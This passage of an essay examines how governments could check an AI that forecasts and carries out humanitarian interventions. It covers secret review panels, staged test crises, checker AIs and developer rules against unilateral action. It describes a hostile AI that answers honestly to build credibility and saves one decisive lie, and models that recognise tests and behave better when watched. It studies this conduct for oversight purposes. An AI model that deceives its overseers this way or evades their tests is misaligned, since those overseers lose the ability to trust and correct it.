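But disclosure can ruin the operation. In the earlier example, publishing an accurate forecast lowered the chance of success from 90% to 60%, because the militia heard it and prepared. The AI could instead show its evidence to a small panel sworn to secrecy and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered it. After the rescue it could release the file, and anyone could confirm that the panel had seen the same one. The panel should include someone acting for the farmers across the border,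 although a representative who learns that the farmers are about to be bombed will find it very hard to keep the secret.

Review afterwards is weaker because it can establish whether the rescue succeeded and how many people died, but not how many the militia would have killed otherwise. Reviewers would have the most trouble judging opponents who blocked a rescue. If 2,000 villagers then died, reviewers could see that the AI's forecast of 8,000 deaths was too high, but they couldn't check its claim that a rescue had a 90% chance of working.

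Penalties are the weakest part. Money in escrow would influence an AI only if it wanted the money or something that the money could buy. Penalizing the company that built the AI or the government that deployed it would give them a reason to be careful, but would not necessarily change what the AI did. People could threaten to switch the AI off, but Keohane notes that sanctions often hurt the people who impose them too, and a government that relied on the AI for its own defence would hesitate to carry out the threat. No later penalty would deter an AI that cared only about the result of this one operation.

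If an AI can't be punished in any way that matters to it, the checks have to come before it acts. The intervener imagined here has only the soldiers, aircraft and money that a state could muster. If other people control these, the panel can withhold them until it is satisfied. This check is stronger than the scheme for states, since the United States needed only its own troops to invade Iraq.

Buchanan and Keohane later became sceptical of letting a democratic coalition authorise force. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they prefer to let a state choose in advance a group of other states that may intervene on its territory, without the Council's approval, in circumstances such as major human rights violations. A state could name an AI in the same way, along with the panel that must approve its forecasts and the chance of success the AI must show. The governments most likely to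 commit massacres are the least likely to sign such an agreement, but if the villagers' government did, it would have consented, at least on paper. The farmers' government would also have to sign, since its citizens would be at risk too.

Buchanan and Keohane consider the Security Council a legitimate body for authorising force, but some of the flaws they list would make it a poor panel for checking an AI. Its most important negotiations are secret, no court reviews its decisions, and permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. A permanent member that owned an AI could block any finding against its own system.

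### An adviser that waits

A panel would naturally start with the AI's record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) explains why a record can mislead even when every past forecast was honest. In the paper, one person must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser earns trust by giving accurate and valuable information, so even a hostile adviser has a reason to be truthful until it can gain more from one lie than it would lose by never being believed again.

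Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI has hostile aims, and the AI then answers 50 minor questions truthfully. If a hostile AI would have lied in one case out of five, it would almost certainly have lied at least once, so the chance that this one is hostile falls to about 1 in 600,000. But if a hostile AI would have told the truth every time in order to be believed later, the 50 answers are no evidence either way, and the chance is still 10%.

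The usual precaution is to start an AI on small decisions and give it more responsibility as it proves itself. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows why this works and where it stops working. In its model, the hidden bias belongs to the person receiving advice rather than the adviser, but the incentive is similar. A biased recipient wants to keep getting honest advice, so they may act as if unbiased while larger stakes lie ahead. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and increases them. The larger the conflict of interest, the smaller the stakes start and the faster they grow.

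Suppose a hostile AI would gain 1 from a successful lie in the first crisis, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, and that nobody would believe it after its first lie. It gains the most by telling the truth three times and lying the fourth time. Growing stakes therefore protect the early decisions but not the last and largest one. In practice the AI may not know which crisis will be the last, and it will keep waiting if it expects a bigger opportunity later.

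A small suspicion that the AI is hostile matters little in an ordinary rescue, where, by the earlier calculation, a government needs to be only about 61% sure that the AI is competent and honest. But a hostile AI would save its one lie for a case where it could do more harm. If the lie could start the regional war that kills 500,000 people, even a 0.44% chance that the AI was hostile would cancel the expected benefit of the rescue.

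### Tests that an AI can recognise

A government could try to make a hostile AI lie early by staging a crisis that looks like the great opportunity the AI is waiting for. If the AI believes the crisis is real, it will lie, and the government will find out without sending anyone to intervene. The test will fail if the AI recognises it, because the AI will then tell the truth.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations, some of each kind, and scored each model by how reliably it ranked a test above a real case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both the models and the people found tests easier to spot when the AI was carrying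 out tasks with software than when it was only chatting. The models date from the first half of 2025, so 0.83 is probably a poor guide to the best systems now, and more likely too low than too high.

Recognising a test also changes how models behave. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported experiments on covert rule-breaking, such as a model secretly withholding information. Making a model more aware that it was being tested reduced its rule-breaking, and making it less aware increased it. Good behaviour in a test can therefore overstate good behaviour elsewhere, though the experiments don't show that the models had hostile aims or a plan to wait.

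The number of staged crises a government needs depends on how many the AI recognizes as staged. Suppose the government starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the AI is hostile and wants to reduce that to 0.44%, the level at which the regional war would cancel the benefit, and that a hostile AI always lies when it believes a crisis is real.

| Share of staged crises the AI recognises | Staged crises without a lie that the government needs |
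|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 15 |
| 90% | 31 |
| 99% | 321 |

This assumes that the AI's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. If one sign gives them all away, such as satellite images with no clouds, 321 tests provide no more evidence than one. A convincing fake is also hard to make, because a real crisis produces thousands of consistent news reports, messages and images, and an AI with internet access can look for them.

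Tests can deter a hostile AI from lying even when they fail to catch a lie. If the government stages crises often and realistically enough that the AI can never be sure whether one is real, the AI must either pass up real opportunities to lie or risk exposure.

### Who could sit on the panel

Human experts could check parts of an AI's forecast even if they can't forecast as well as it does. A regional specialist can check whether an intercepted order uses the dialect of the commander who is supposed to have sent it. An engineer can check that a bridge would carry the vehicles. It is harder to check how the AI combined a million such details into a 90% forecast. Deeks and colleagues warn that a state using machine learning may be unable to explain why it used force, even if it wants to. They add that a system designed to explain its recommendations might help states explain their decisions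 better than they do now. Renic worries that an AI's errors may be as bad as people's and harder to find and correct.

Experts who can't follow an AI's reasoning may approve everything or block too much. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 rescues like the one in the worked example and forecasts a 90% chance of success for each. The forecast is right for 950 of them, but the true chance for the other 50 is only 20%. A panel blocks 30 of the 50 bad rescues but also 190 of the good ones. With a harm weight of 2, each good rescue is worth 4,400 lives, so blocking 190 loses 836,000. Each bad rescue loses 6,800, so blocking 30 saves 204,000, about a quarter of what the panel loses by blocking good ones.

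The balance changes if one of the 50 bad rescues would start the regional war, with a loss of a million weighted lives. The panel has a 60% chance of blocking that rescue, which makes the good and harm done by its vetoes about equal. So a veto by people who forecast worse than the AI is worth having mainly as protection against catastrophe and deceit. For ordinary errors, the experts would do better to send their objections back to the AI and see whether its forecast changes.

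Another AI could check the forecasts, since it could follow reasoning that people can't and work quickly enough to matter in a crisis. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

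If two AIs are each wrong in 10% of crises and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1%. If the second is wrong in half of the crises where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 5%. A government could therefore choose a second AI for its differences from the first instead of its accuracy, train it on other data, and pay its developer for every mistake it finds in the first AI's forecasts. That wouldn't help if the same war served both systems' goals.

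Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and independent testing companies, already examine new AI models for dangerous abilities. To check an AI's forecasts, they would have to confirm that the system used to request troops is the same one that produced the forecasting record, because developers update their models often and a small change can alter behaviour. They would need access to the system without its developer's supervision, and funding from someone other than the developer. Like the Red Cross, they may also find that helping to decide on wars would lose them the trust of countries that fear being attacked, and with it access to the information from those countries that they need to judge well.

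### Separating the forecaster from the intervener

All of these checkers examine an AI that both forecasts and acts. Another approach is to get the forecast from a separate system that only forecasts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would produce theories to explain its observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions. In June 2025 Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

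If the design worked, it would deal with Sobel's problem directly, because a system with no goals has no reason to build up credibility for later use. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

A guardrail like this would block every humanitarian intervention, because it counts only the harm an action causes. Even the rescue with a 90% chance of success is expected to kill 1,400 people. To be useful here, the guardrail would also have to forecast what would happen without the rescue, and people would have to assign a harm weight to that outcome. The forecast would be the same one that nobody can check when the intervening AI makes it.

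An earlier paper by Bengio and other colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proposes that when several theories fit the evidence, an action should be judged by a cautious theory that is still plausible, rather than by the average across theories. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the militia's patron will stay out, which would give the rescue a 90% chance of success, and a 20% chance that it will join, which would reduce the chance of success to 40%. The average is 80%, so the rescue passes, but under the cautious theory it has a 40% chance and fails. This rule protects well against a disaster that the average hides, but it also rejects many rescues that would have worked, and someone has to decide how unlikely a theory must be before the guardrail can ignore it.

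Separation doesn't remove the need for checking either. Examiners would have to establish that the forecaster has no aims, and the evidence about tests suggests this would be hard. Its developers might also bias it by accident, for example by rewarding it in training for answers that people liked. A forecaster without goals can still influence events when people believe it, as with the villagers who join a rescue only if they expect it to work. Asking it what would happen if nobody heard its answer avoids that influence, but the answer would be wrong for a government that planned to publish it.

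### What developers tell their models

Two of the companies that build the most capable models already give them rules about acting alone. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution for its Claude models. If Claude thinks it should depart from what the people it works for want, Anthropic asks it to choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, and to avoid drastic action on its own.

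Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, and it may be unable to verify a claim, take time to think or consult someone it trusts. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Because many copies of Claude run at once, the same mistake can be repeated many times. Anthropic also warns that a chain of reasonable-looking steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. All these reasons would apply to an AI deciding whether to send troops.

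Some of these reasons would lose their force if the AI could forecast as well as the one imagined here, but another of Anthropic's reasons would not. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident that acting against human oversight would be good, that Claude might be right, and that people with the same evidence might agree. But people don't have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that they can rightly trust anyway. Nobody can yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to tell a justified exception from a dangerous one, so Anthropic accepts that not acting against oversight will sometimes mean losing something good.

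In the worked example, following the rule loses 5,800 lives each time an accurate 90% forecast goes unused. The rule is still worth following if enough of the AIs that would act alone are mistaken or hostile. If one in 200 of those acting alone would start the regional war, the expected loss is 5,000 weighted lives, more than the 4,400 that an ordinary rescue gains.

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, reach much the same conclusion more directly. They allow a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and from the Spec itself. They specifically rule out enforcing laws or morality on the model's own initiative, such as through whistleblowing or vigilantism. A humanitarian intervention that nobody had asked for would clearly be enforcing morality. Among other risks, OpenAI wants to avoid a model pursuing the wrong goal because it misunderstood its task or because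 somebody misled it.

Neither company forbids its models to forecast. An AI that followed these rules could still tell a government that a rescue had a 90% chance of success, show its evidence and argue for sending the troops, but it would have to accept the government's decision. The rules apply only to models that these companies train to follow them, and Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and may not fully fit models it builds for specialised purposes. A government that wanted an AI to plan or launch interventions could order a specialised model or train its own.
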